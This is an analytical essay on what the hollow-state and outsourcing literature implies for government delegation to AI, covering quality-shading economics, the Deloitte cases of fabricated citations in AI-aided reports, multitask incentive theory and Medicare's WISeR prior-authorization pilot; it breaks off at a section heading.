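# Lessons of the hollow state literature for delegating government functions to AI

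## What the hollow state literature found and what delegating to AI means

"Hollow state" is a public administration term for a government that relies on third parties to deliver services and act in its name, but still funds the work and remains formally responsible for it. For example, a city might pay a charity to shelter homeless people. Scholars have studied such arrangements since the early 1990s, often in health and social services. Their work is relevant to AI because an agency that lets an AI system process claims or draft reports must similarly answer for work its own staff did not do.

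The term "hollow state" is a metaphor taken from the "hollow corporation", a company that sells what other firms make. Terry (2005), in *The Thinning of Administrative Institutions in the Hollow State*, credited H. Brinton Milward, Keith Provan and a co-author with bringing the term into the field in 1993. Milward and Provan (2000), in *Governing the Hollow State*, applied it to governments' growing use of outside bodies, often nonprofits, and mainly asked which controls and incentives make contracted services work.

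Milward and Provan's best-known evidence comes from mental health care in four US cities. In each city, people with severe mental illness got treatment, housing and other help from a network of separate organizations, so a client's outcome depended on several providers. The two researchers compared clients' outcomes with the structure of each network and published a first theory of the results in 1995. A strong central agency mattered more than dense ties among all the providers. Clients did best where one core agency coordinated the network, where the state controlled that agency directly rather than through intermediaries, where the system had been stable for some time, and where funding was not too scarce.

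Four cities is a very small sample to support four explanations, and the two researchers called their theory preliminary. *Managing the hollow state* (Milward and Provan, 2003) revisited it after a study that followed one city's system for four years. All four cities relied on networks of providers, so the comparison suggests what makes such a network perform better or worse, but it cannot show whether a public agency would have done better by itself. Milward and Provan also said their research had raised, but not answered, the question of how contracting affects a government's legitimacy in the eyes of its citizens.

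Terry focused more on the agencies that delegate the work. He criticized New Public Management, a family of reforms that brought contracting out, deregulation and other business methods into government. He argued that these reforms hollow out the state and leave "thin" institutions, meaning agencies too weak and fragile to administer well. If he is right, delegation can harm an agency even when the outside party does good work, because staff who no longer do a job may lose the expertise to specify, judge and correct it (the agency's smart-buyer capacity). But Terry offered more argument than measurement, and he conceded that there was no settled judgment on the reforms yet.

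Whether outsourcing works is still partly unsettled. The Institute for Government (2019), a British think tank, listed some spectacular failures: the army had to provide security at the London Olympics, and the firms G4S and Serco charged the justice ministry for tagging offenders who had left the country. But it also found that government saved a lot of money in the 1980s and 1990s by hiring firms for catering, maintenance, cleaning and waste collection, and that competition made in-house teams more efficient. Its evidence on front-line services was more mixed. A follow-up, *Government outsourcing*, added that the improvement in in-house teams had since weakened one of the main arguments for private provision.

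Reviews of the wider evidence reach similar conclusions. Petersen, Hjelmar and Vrangbæk reviewed the international studies in 2018 and found that savings had shrunk over time and were larger for technical services such as waste and water than for social services such as nursing homes. They also found little information on quality. This matters because a contractor can save money by lowering quality that the contract does not specify (quality shading), which would be counted as a success in a study that measures only costs. Christopher Hood and Ruth Dixon examined three decades of reform in UK central government and concluded in 2015 that costs and complaints had both risen.

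Computing is probably the nearest precedent for AI. By 2007 annual spending on IT outsourcing deals in the UK had reached about £12.7 billion, according to Holyrood's *Outsourced IT typically more efficient, finds Institute for Government*. After 2011 some departments took more of the work back and spent less with some of the largest suppliers. *Outsourcing, bureaucracy and public value* concludes from the British experience that selective outsourcing of IT worked, alongside a rebuilding of government's own capabilities. The hollow state literature is therefore more useful as a list of things that can go wrong, each under certain conditions, than as a case against contracting.

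### Principals and agents

Explanations of these failures often use the terms "principal" and "agent". A principal delegates a task to an agent, which has aims or information of its own. ("Agent" here does not mean an AI agent, which is software that carries out many steps by itself.) Say a city pays a firm for every pothole it fills. The city wants roads that last, the firm wants the fee, and only the firm's crew knows how well it packed the asphalt. Problems arise only when the city and the firm differ in both aims and knowledge. If the firm cared only about lasting roads, its private knowledge would do no harm, and if the city could easily inspect every repair, the firm would have little chance to cheat. Airoldi (2022), in *Strengthening public organisations*, presents this as a grid, with information asymmetry along one side and opportunism along the other. A principal can inspect more,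 tie pay to results or look for agents who share its goals, but each of these takes money or effort.

An agency that uses AI often delegates to two parties, a vendor and the AI system itself. The vendor, meaning the firm that supplies, adapts or runs the system, is an agent in the ordinary sense. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that vendors may cite trade secrets to resist audits and may design their products so that switching to a competitor is expensive. It is harder to say whether the AI system is also an agent. Staff often cannot tell how it reached an output, so the gap in knowledge remains. But the system earns no fee and has no contract to lose, so it is unclear what tying its pay to results would mean.

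### Automation as outsourcing

Dickinson and Yates (2021), two Australian researchers on public services, appear to have been the first to apply this literature directly to AI. *From external provision to technological outsourcing* treats AI-supported automation as a kind of outsourcing, with technology as the provider. They made this comparison partly because governments lacked solid evidence about what the new automation would do, while outsourcing had been studied for decades. They used that research to draw lessons about the likely effects of automation, which they thought could bring both improvements and risks, and outlined principles to help an agency decide whether to automate a particular process.

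They seem right to treat contracting as a decision about each function separately. A government can contract out its catering and keep its probation service, and the British evidence suggests that those two choices can turn out very differently. The same goes for automating a mailroom and automating a benefits decision.

Arvind Salem has since made a related suggestion about the courts in The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*. When an agency relies on AI, nobody can say for certain which factors the system considered, and Salem proposed that the literature on outsourcing could help judges with this problem.

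The label "technological outsourcing" is imperfect because a firm takes over the task in ordinary outsourcing, whereas in automation a firm may be closely involved, loosely involved or not involved at all. That difference affects who stands to gain from cutting corners.

### Four forms of delegation

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make decisions or produce work that agency staff used to handle. It includes cases where staff have the final say but the AI system settles the outcome in practice. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* notes that people tend to defer to an algorithm's recommendation even when their job is to check it. Delegation takes at least four forms, which differ in who does the work and who knows about it.

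In the most familiar form of delegation, an employee uses a tool the agency has bought. For example, a caseworker asks Copilot, Microsoft's commercial assistant, to summarize a file, and then decides the case. The agency keeps its staff and formally still makes the decision. But it usually can't inspect the product because, as Salem points out, commercial license terms often withhold a tool's architecture and training data from the government that buys it.

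A vendor may instead run a service with AI. Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65, is testing this in a pilot called WISeR, where private firms use AI to help review whether certain treatments qualify for coverage. This form is closest to classic contracting, since a firm holds the contract, does the task and gets paid.

Sometimes an agency delegates to AI without knowing it, because a contractor uses a model to do what it sold as human work. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department, after an academic found that the report cited works that do not exist. Deloitte disclosed its use of a large language model only in the corrected version.

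An agency can also run its own system. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry has set up an in-house team of young officials, "AI Sapiens", to build tools for the civil service and reduce its reliance on outside providers. One of the team's tools searches for news on AI trends, and the ministry shares the resulting analysis with other agencies every morning. Such a tool may be only partly in-house, because officials can build it on a model that a company trained. The Institute for Government describes a similar range for public services in general, with many mixed options between in-house delivery and full outsourcing, each with its own degree of government control.

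Real cases mix these forms. Arkansas hired a software company in 2016 to build an algorithm that would assess the needs of disabled patients. The company built the tool, but the state applied it to people's care. Salem recounts that an amputee lost hours of home care because the algorithm registered no "foot problems". AI systems also differ in how much of a decision they make. ANZSOG's *Implementing AI in the public sector* (2023), a summary of a later article that Dickinson co-wrote, contrasts full automation, which blurs responsibility for the outcome, with systems whose suggestions officials can override.

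### How much the US government uses AI

The United States publishes unusually detailed figures. Its Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, collects a yearly inventory of AI "use cases". The latest, for 2025, lists 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of these as "high-impact". The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of those, including a tool that summarizes clinical data.

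Whether AI use doubled in a year depends on the baseline. Government Executive counts 1,757 uses in 2024, which makes the growth 105%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a lower figure because an updated list for 2024, which FedScoop also reported on, has 2,133 entries. Some of the growth also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed how it reports, with no major change in what it does.

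The total is a poor measure of how much work agencies have delegated to AI. It includes pilots and plans, and about 9% of the entries are systems that agencies have already retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status had not got past the pilot stage. But the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report at all, and everyday chatbots are probably undercounted because, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report certain widely used commercial AI separately, in consolidated form. FedScoop reports that, according to an OMB official, more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

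The figures give a rough idea of which forms of delegation are common. Microsoft's Copilot alone accounts for 102 of the listed uses. Most entries do not identify who developed the system, but among the roughly 1,600 that do, Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing about 63%. For systems in full operation the share was 72%, and agencies had built the other 28% entirely by themselves. Brookings suggests that the gap may exist because newer projects draw on better in-house skills, or because agencies can build a prototype but need a vendor to put it into operation. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The figures also leave out undisclosed use of AI by contractors in work they sell as human, because agencies cannot report uses they don't know about.

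The "high-impact" label deserves some suspicion because it applies only where AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow." A system that ranks cases for an official to sign off could in practice decide most of them without being labeled high-impact. Agencies decided that 110 uses that at first looked high-impact were not. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed systems that agencies did label high-impact lacked some of the risk information OMB requires.

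### When a finding carries over

Most of the evidence on the hollow state concerns charities, clinics, cleaning firms and IT suppliers. A finding about them carries over to AI only if the conditions that produced it also hold for AI. When the finding is that delegation caused some harm, testing this means identifying how the harm came about, listing the conditions it depended on, and checking whether they are present in the particular form of delegation and kind of AI system. If they are absent, the same harm may still arise through another mechanism.

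Much of the research on AI in government gives too little weight to the kind of system involved. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of highly cited recent papers on the subject. They judged that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system under study could support, and that 31% used one kind of system to motivate the work and then studied another. They sort systems into five types: systems whose rules people wrote by hand, "glass-box" models, "black-box" models, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and agentic systems. An auditor can trace a refusal of benefits through hand-written rules, though this may be slow if there are thousands of them. With a black-box model, the auditor may never find the reason for the refusal. A lesson about lost oversight could therefore apply to one system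 and not the other, even if the same vendor sold both.

Under the test, the finding on quality shading can apply to a vendor but not to the AI system. Quality shading requires someone who keeps the money saved by lowering quality, which a vendor on a fixed fee does and the AI system does not.

It is less obvious whether Milward and Provan's result about strong central agencies applies to AI. The result came from places where many organizations served the same clients and a person's welfare depended on all of them together. A benefits office might be in a similar situation if one vendor's voicebot takes a claimant's calls, another vendor's model scores the claim for fraud and a third vendor's model drafts the decision letter. The claimant then depends on all three systems, much as the patients in the four cities depended on their clinics and housing charities, and it would make sense for the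 office to put one unit in charge of them. The result doesn't apply to an employee who summarizes documents with a chatbot, because no client depends on several providers at once.

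## How cost cutting lowers quality that a contract cannot specify

The standard economic explanation of quality shading comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a firm, and applies the answer to prisons. A contract can specify the number of beds in a prison, but not everything that makes a prison safe. A firm that hires less qualified guards may therefore save money, make the prison more violent and still comply with the contract. Both sides may see that the prison has got worse, but the government can't prove it to a court. Economists call this kind of quality non-contractible.

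This is a theory, and the three economists thought it could organize the dispute over private prisons but not necessarily resolve it. But its conditions are exact, so it is fairly easy to check whether they hold for AI.

### The model step by step

One manager runs the prison, either as a contractor or as a public employee. A contract fixes a basic service and a price. The manager can then put effort into cutting costs (e) or into improving quality (i). Society's benefit B and the manager's running cost C become:

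B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service. c(e) is the money that cost cutting saves, and b(e) is the quality it destroys. β(i) is the value of the improvements, minus what they cost to provide. Each unit of effort also costs the manager one unit of money. Savings and improvements get harder to find as the manager puts in more effort, so c(e) and β(i) rise more and more slowly.

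If a contract could cover everything, the two sides would choose the efforts that make c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i as large as possible. The manager would stop cutting costs when one more unit of effort saved just one unit of money, after subtracting the lost quality. With a prime for the effect of a little more effort, the ideal is:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

Real contracts leave gaps, so someone must have the right to decide what the contract leaves open. This right is called residual control. Hart and colleagues assign it to the prison's owner, but add that the right to run the prison for a few years may matter more than owning the building.

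A contractor has residual control and can cut costs without asking. It keeps the whole saving, while the government bears the whole loss of quality. The contractor therefore stops at:

c′(e) = 1

The contractor's condition no longer includes the lost quality, so the contractor cuts too much whenever cutting does harm. But the government doesn't have to pay for improvements it never ordered, so the contractor has to negotiate a new price for them. Under the model's assumption that the two sides split the gain 50:50, the contractor stops at ½β′(i) = 1, which means too little improvement.

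A public employee needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The two sides bargain over the saving minus the damage, so the employee has to take lost quality into account. But the employee's stake is smaller. Once the idea is known inside the organization, the government can replace the employee and still get part of the benefit. The symbol λ (lambda) stands for the share it cannot get without that person. The two sides split this share equally, so the employee stops at:

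(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

A contractor gets half of the gain from improving quality and an employee gets λ/2 of it, so the contractor has more reason to improve quality unless λ is 1, meaning that the employee is irreplaceable. Contracting can therefore raise quality as well as lower it, although in the model a contractor always has lower costs. Hart and colleagues suggested that private provision is better on both cost and quality in "arguably most" cases.

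### A worked example

Suppose that effort e spent on cutting costs saves c(e) = 4√e and destroys quality worth b(e) = e, and that λ is 1. At the margin, each unit of effort saves 2/√e and destroys quality worth 1. The contractor ignores the lost quality and sets 2/√e equal to 1, the marginal cost of effort, which gives e = 4. The ideal level counts the lost quality, so 2/√e − 1 = 1 and e = 1. The employee sets half of (2/√e − 1) equal to 1, which gives e = 4/9.

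| Who chooses | Effort e | Saving | Quality lost | Net gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Contractor | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Public employee | 4/9 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

The contractor saves three times as much as the employee does, but the damage and the effort offset the entire saving. A government that expects this can insist on a lower price at the start, but the contractor then bears the loss.

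The result depends heavily on how much harm the cuts do. If they did a tenth of the damage, the contractor would still choose e = 4, but the net gain would be 3.6, against about 2.81 for the employee. If they did twice the damage, the contractor would again choose 4 and society would lose 4 overall. (Hart and colleagues exclude cuts that destroy more than they save, although they admit that these can happen, for example when a firm fails to train its guards.)

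The comparison also depends on λ. With the original damage and possible improvements worth β(i) = 4√i, the contractor's total net gain is 3. An irreplaceable employee achieves 4.78, but an employee with a λ of 0.4 achieves only 2.55. So an agency that gives its staff little reason to make improvements may do worse than a contractor that lowers quality to cut costs.

Eggleston (2024), in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*, cites two findings that fit this pattern. Contracting out made bus services more efficient, but contracting out ambulances increased deaths. A late bus is easy to notice and usually does limited harm, whereas the care an ambulance crew gives on the way to hospital is harder to specify, and a small lapse can kill. These differences may explain the findings, though bus and ambulance services differ in many other ways too.

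Competition could restrain a contractor. If parents can judge a school and move their children, a school that cuts quality loses pupils and so bears some of the harm itself. Hart and colleagues left competition out of their main model. Competition rarely helps when a government decides something about a person, because a claimant can't take a refused claim to a rival benefits office.

Their main model also assumes that the government acts in society's interest. When they relax this assumption, corruption leads to too much contracting, because a politician can get a larger bribe for a private contract than for a public post. Patronage leads to too little contracting, because politicians can use public jobs to win support. Eggleston adds nonprofits, which may keep to the spirit of a contract in situations it doesn't cover if their mission matches what the government wants.

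### What the terms mean for AI

Suppose a vendor runs an AI system that reviews benefit claims for a fixed fee per claim. The parts of the model apply to this case roughly as follows.

| Term | Private prison | AI review of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Saving, c(e) | Fewer or cheaper guards | A cheaper model, less computation per case, fewer human checkers |
| Lost quality, b(e) | More violence | Wrong refusals, thin reasons, neglect of unusual cases |
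| Improvement, β(i) | Better security | Clearer letters, fewer mistakes on rare cases |
| Residual control | The right to change staffing and procedures | The right to change the model, its thresholds and the amount of checking |
| λ | How much a warden's idea depends on keeping that warden | How much an in-house improvement depends on keeping the person who built it |

A vendor can cut costs in many ways. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a technical paper on checking what AI providers actually run, lists several, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the model's numbers less precisely, dropping earlier parts of a long conversation or limiting the model's reasoning. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that sells access to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but serves one with 70 billion. The customer cannot see the model's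 weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or the machines it runs on, so the switch is hard to detect.

Secretly replacing a model that the contract names is a breach rather than quality shading. But if the contract asks only for "AI-assisted review", switching to a cheaper model is shading, because the cheaper model also meets that requirement. The vendor could also keep the same model and give each human checker 60 files an hour instead of 20. This would still comply with a contract that requires only that a person check each file.

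The damage may be hard to see in an average. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a cheaper model may produce much the same output on simple tasks, so tests with simple questions miss the downgrade. In a hypothetical batch of 100 claims, 95 are routine and 5 are unusual. An expensive model gets all the routine claims and 4 of the unusual ones right, scoring 99%. A cheap model gets all the routine claims but only 1 of the unusual ones right, scoring 96%. If the contract requires 95%, both pass, even though the cheap model gives the wrong decision to four out of five people with unusual circumstances.

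Papers like these show that a provider has the means and a motive to cut quality, but not how often vendors do this to government agencies. Some savings will be harmless. For example, a vendor may replace an old AI model with a newer one that is both cheaper and better. The damage to quality, b(e), is then close to zero, so the economic model favors contracting.

A vendor with many customers also has reason to keep its general-purpose model good, since customers could leave. But most of them don't care how well the model handles an obscure rule on disability benefits. So market pressure will probably protect qualities that all customers want, such as fluent writing, much better than qualities that only one agency's claimants need.

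### Who controls updates and thresholds

Residual control over an AI system often means control over a few settings. Suppose the system sends a claim to a human whenever its confidence is below 90%. Lowering this threshold to 80% cuts costs because fewer claims go to humans, but the system then settles more of the doubtful claims alone, even though neither the software nor the contract has changed. A new threshold can affect every claim from the next morning, whereas a prison firm that wants to save money has to change its staffing prison by prison.

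When staff use a commercial assistant, the vendor usually decides when to update or retire the model, and the agency decides what its staff may do with the output. When a vendor runs the whole service, it may control the model, the threshold and the number of checkers, except where the contract limits that control. An agency that runs its own model can keep control of all three. Legal ownership does not guarantee this control, because an agency might own the software and the data but leave the threshold to the firm that operates them.

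An agency can write some of this control into the contract by requiring the vendor to give notice before each update, run old claims through the new version and wait for approval. This would make the vendor more like the public employee in the model, who has to ask before cutting costs.

However, asking permission helps only if the person who gives it can judge the damage. Hart and colleagues assume that both sides can see how much quality a cut will destroy, even though neither can prove it to a court. With AI, an in-house team that asks its manager to approve a cheaper model may have no good estimate of how many unusual cases the model will get wrong, and then the manager can't bargain over the damage. So keeping the work in-house has less of an advantage when nobody in the agency can evaluate the system.

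### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte used AI in place of some human work on a contract for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, and refunded part of its fee in 2025. The department had hired the firm in December 2024 to review the IT system behind its automated welfare penalties. CFO Dive reports that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000. Letters the department released show that Deloitte refunded the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of that amount.

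Two of the nonexistent works were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The report also quoted a judge in a case about unlawful welfare debts, misspelled her name and attributed the words to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, alerted the media.

The department had approved only one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool on its own cloud account for analyzing computer code. According to a letter from Deloitte that the Department of Finance released, the firm's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format citations before delivering the report. Deloitte told the finance department that it had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

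This was residual control in practice, since the client had a say over AI on its own system but the contractor decided how to prepare the footnotes. The employment department wrote in its letter that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department also disputed Deloitte's statement that it had explained the cause of the errors, and wrote that nobody had told the department about the role of AI.

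The payment terms gave Deloitte a reason to save labor. The department paid in instalments, the last of which depended on a final report that met professional quality standards. If the price did not vary with the hours worked, Deloitte gained from any time that AI saved on the footnotes. Nothing in the letters suggests that the firm meant to deliver a worse report. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) said that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. But the model requires only that the contractor keep the savings and not bear the full cost of the damage, whatever its intentions.

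The case is only partly an example of quality shading, because the contract did mention quality and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations used that clause to get money back. It could do so because a false reference is unusually easy to prove. Even so, the department missed the problem at first. Three days before the final version, its staff sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting faults in the footnotes and references, mainly broken links and page numbers. Officials checked the references one by one only after the press inquiries. In their spreadsheet, which the department also released, they marked some works as nonexistent and many others as impossible to find.

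One dispute in the letters comes closer to the kind of quality that a contract cannot specify. The academic objected that Deloitte had cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a modular design for the IT system, when the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte's draft reply called the conflict "largely academic in nature". A court could easily establish that the title was wrong, but would find it much harder to judge whether Deloitte had understood the article.

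A later case suggests that disclosing the use of AI isn't enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, describes a A$166,000 study for Western Australia on merging three universities. Deloitte stated in the report that it had used generative AI, but the report still cited sources that do not exist and, in one place, gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when it was A$659 million. The state asked for a refund after outsiders found the mistakes. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a Canadian report on a shortage of nurses and doctors that attached real researchers' names to fake studies.

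These cases came to light because anyone can look up a title or add two numbers. Weaker analysis is harder to notice and to prove, so the cases are little evidence of how often AI causes it. They also don't show that reports written with AI are worse on average than reports written without it, since nobody in these cases compared the two.

### Can cheaper measurement solve the problem?

AI may also reduce the problem, because some of its output is easy to measure. An agency can't rerun a prison guard's shift, but it can run a thousand old claims through an AI system overnight and compare the answers with its own decisions. It can repeat the test after every update and have another model grade the system's letters. It could then put minimum scores in the contract and pay more for higher ones, which would let it enforce quality that contracts used to leave out.

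*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that pay an AI provider according to the quality of its output. The customer can't see which model the provider used, but can start with a rough, cheap check, such as measuring the length of an answer, and pay for a careful evaluation only when the first result makes it worthwhile. In experiments on question answering and code generation, these contracts did better than ones that fixed the amount of checking in advance.

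But the cost of checking can cancel the benefit. In one of their examples, a good model costs the provider 1 and gives the customer a benefit of 2, while a bad model costs nothing and gives no benefit. The customer can't tell them apart with the rough check, and a careful check costs 1. To get the good model, the customer has to spend 1 on the careful check and pay the provider 1, which uses up the whole benefit. If the customer could trust the provider, the two could share a gain of 1.

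Checking at random should reduce the cost of inspection. In theory, a customer could bring the expected cost close to zero by inspecting very rarely and promising a huge payment whenever an inspection goes well. Saig and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, so they consider customers who cannot commit to a rate of inspection, or who never pay more after an inspection than without one. Random checks can still help in either case. An agency might reasonably adopt a modest version, in which it carries out surprise audits and deducts payment for any faults it finds.

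It is also easier to measure whether a program passes its tests than whether a decision about disability care is good. Past decisions on claims are a reliable standard only if they were right, and a grader may score a letter that sounds thorough above one that addresses the claimant's problem. Some of the quality will therefore probably remain unmeasured, and paying for the part that is measured can make the rest worse.

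Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why paying for measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work. In their example, a teacher can spend time on basic skills, which tests measure, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which they don't. If the school pays for test scores, the teacher gives up a chance to earn more with each hour spent on creative thinking, and so may shift time to basic skills even if the school values them less.

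The result depends on how the two tasks affect each other. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured task. Let C₁₂ stand for how much work on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ for how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly. The best reward for the measured task has the same sign as:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

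If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the best reward for test scores is zero. This can hold even when the tests are perfectly accurate. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the school should reward test scores more strongly than it would if the tasks were unrelated.

Paying an AI vendor for speed and average accuracy could either lower or raise the quality of work that the contract does not measure. The vendor's engineers have limited time, and they will tend to spend it on speed and average accuracy rather than on rare cases or the reasons in refusal letters. But a generally better model may improve all of these. Rewards for measured accuracy are therefore safer when the vendor earns them by buying a better model than when it earns them by tuning the system to the agency's test. Rewards for money saved are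 riskier, because a wrong refusal also saves money. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which pays AI vendors a share of savings, raises this problem.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that fixed pay can be the best arrangement when the unmeasured task is essential. Fixed pay relies on people who will do some good work without extra pay, as many teachers and caseworkers do. The result is less reassuring when an agency hires a vendor, because a fixed fee lets the contractor in Hart and colleagues' model keep every saving. The agency could therefore face a bad choice between a flat fee that rewards cost cutting and a bonus that rewards whatever the agency measures.

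Dividing the work is one way to avoid this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker ones. A benefits office could pay a vendor by results to transcribe forms and find missing documents, and leave judgments about unusual circumstances to salaried staff. But someone has to recognize which claims are unusual. If the vendor's system sorts the claims, the vendor is again doing work that isn't measured, unless staff also check a random sample of the claims the system classified as routine.

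## Medicare's WISeR pilot, where AI vendors are paid a share of savings

Under prior authorization, a doctor asks the insurer for approval before treating a patient and may not be paid without it. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, has used it for only a few services, such as implanted spinal stimulators and recurring ambulance rides, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, extended it to more than a dozen services in six states through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot. Private technology firms do the reviews, and CMS pays them a share of the money that Medicare saves.

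The pilot runs in six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington), with one vendor in each. It applies to services including epidural steroid injections, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It is due to end on December 31, 2031, after two three-year agreement periods, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the design, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect up to 6.4 million people.

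There is a reasonable case for more review. Doctors who earn a fee for each service have a reason to order care that patients don't need. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) sets out this argument before criticizing the pilot. Some Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans people can choose instead of traditional Medicare, also told CMS that with similar software, approval was almost instant for services with very clear clinical criteria (CMS, 2025).

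But those reports came from the insurers themselves, and fast approvals don't show that the refusals were right. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), House Democrats cited a 2022 inspector general's report, which found that the same kind of plan routinely used prior authorization to deny services that met Medicare's guidelines.

### How a request becomes a payment or a refusal

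Doctors in the six states can seek payment for a WISeR service in three ways, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The "regular contractors" in the table are private health insurers that process and pay Medicare claims.

| What the doctor does | What happens next | If the vendor refuses |
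|---|---|---|
| Asks the vendor for approval before treatment | The vendor reviews the request | The doctor can resubmit. If the doctor treats the patient anyway, the regular contractor denies the claim, and the denial is open to appeal |
| Asks the regular contractor for approval before treatment | The contractor forwards the request to the vendor, which reviews it | The same |
| Treats the patient without asking | The contractor holds the claim while the vendor reviews the medical records | The contractor denies the claim, and the denial is open to appeal |

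The vendor makes the decision in all three cases, and the regular contractor pays or denies the claim accordingly. CMS describes prior authorization as optional, but a doctor who skips it has to provide the service before finding out whether Medicare will pay.

A request also has to pass through several organizations. When a doctor applies directly to the vendor, the vendor checks that the service, doctor and patient fall under the pilot, then notifies the regular contractor. The contractor gets a tracking number from Medicare's claims system, which can take 24 to 36 hours, and sends it to the vendor, which passes it to the doctor. The vendor also sends its decision to the contractor through another Medicare system.

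According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the vendor has 72 hours to respond, but a request that goes through the regular contractor may need more time before it reaches the vendor and after the vendor responds. The doctor could therefore wait considerably longer than 72 hours even if the vendor meets its deadline. The guide requires vendors to have a faster procedure when delay could endanger a patient's life or health.

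Appeals apply only to denied claims, so a doctor whose request is refused has to treat the patient and bill Medicare before appealing. The doctor can instead resubmit the request any number of times. But if the doctor gives up and cancels the treatment, there is no claim, and nobody can overturn the refusal on appeal.

### What Medicare pays for

Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, so they earn no more from a refusal than from an approval, but the WISeR vendors earn money only when they refuse. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refused request on the average that Medicare spends on the service in that region. CMS then applies a discount, the vendor's percentage and an adjustment for quality. For a claim refused after treatment, CMS starts with the amount Medicare would have paid.

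EFF puts the vendors' share at up to 20% of savings. If a treatment costs Medicare $5,000 on average and the vendor gets 20%, then, ignoring the discount, the vendor earns $1,000 for refusing the treatment and nothing for approving it.

The quality adjustment changes these figures only slightly. Low scores for accuracy and timeliness reduce payments by 5% to 10%, according to the pilot's Data Reporting Guide, which EFF obtained from CMS. At the maximum reduction, the vendor still earns $900 from the refusal in this example. If a wrong refusal costs the vendor an extra $100 in clinicians' time and repeated reviews, wrong refusals are profitable on average unless resubmissions and appeals reverse about eight in nine of them.

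A low quality score reduces all of a vendor's payments, not only those for wrong refusals. A vendor that earns $10 million from correct refusals would lose $1 million by falling to the lowest score. If it earned $900 from each wrong refusal, it would need about 1,100 of them to make up the loss, so the adjustment may well deter a vendor from making a few hundred. But once a vendor has the lowest score, more wrong refusals bring no further quality deductions. CMS then has to rely on stronger penalties, such as withholding payment altogether or removing the vendor from the pilot.

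This incentive is stronger than the one in the quality-shading model, where a contractor gains by spending less on its own work. A WISeR vendor pays for its own reviews, so it can gain that way too, but CMS also gives it a share of what Medicare saves on the patient's treatment.

Paying vendors a share of savings has some advantages. It gives them a strong financial reason to get better at finding waste, which regular contractors on cost-based pay have little reason to do. Medicare also pays the vendors only if they save it money. If nearly all the refusals are correct, Medicare keeps most of the savings and patients avoid treatments that would not have helped them.

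The consultancy PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* compares WISeR's payment model with that of Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors, which review claims after payment and keep a share of the money they recover. A health IT consultant interviewed by Think Global Health called this kind of pay uncommon in government programs. The timing matters more than the novelty, because a recovery auditor decides after the patient has been treated, so a mistake costs the doctor or hospital money. A wrong refusal of prior authorization can leave the patient without the treatment.

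### Safeguards against wrong refusals

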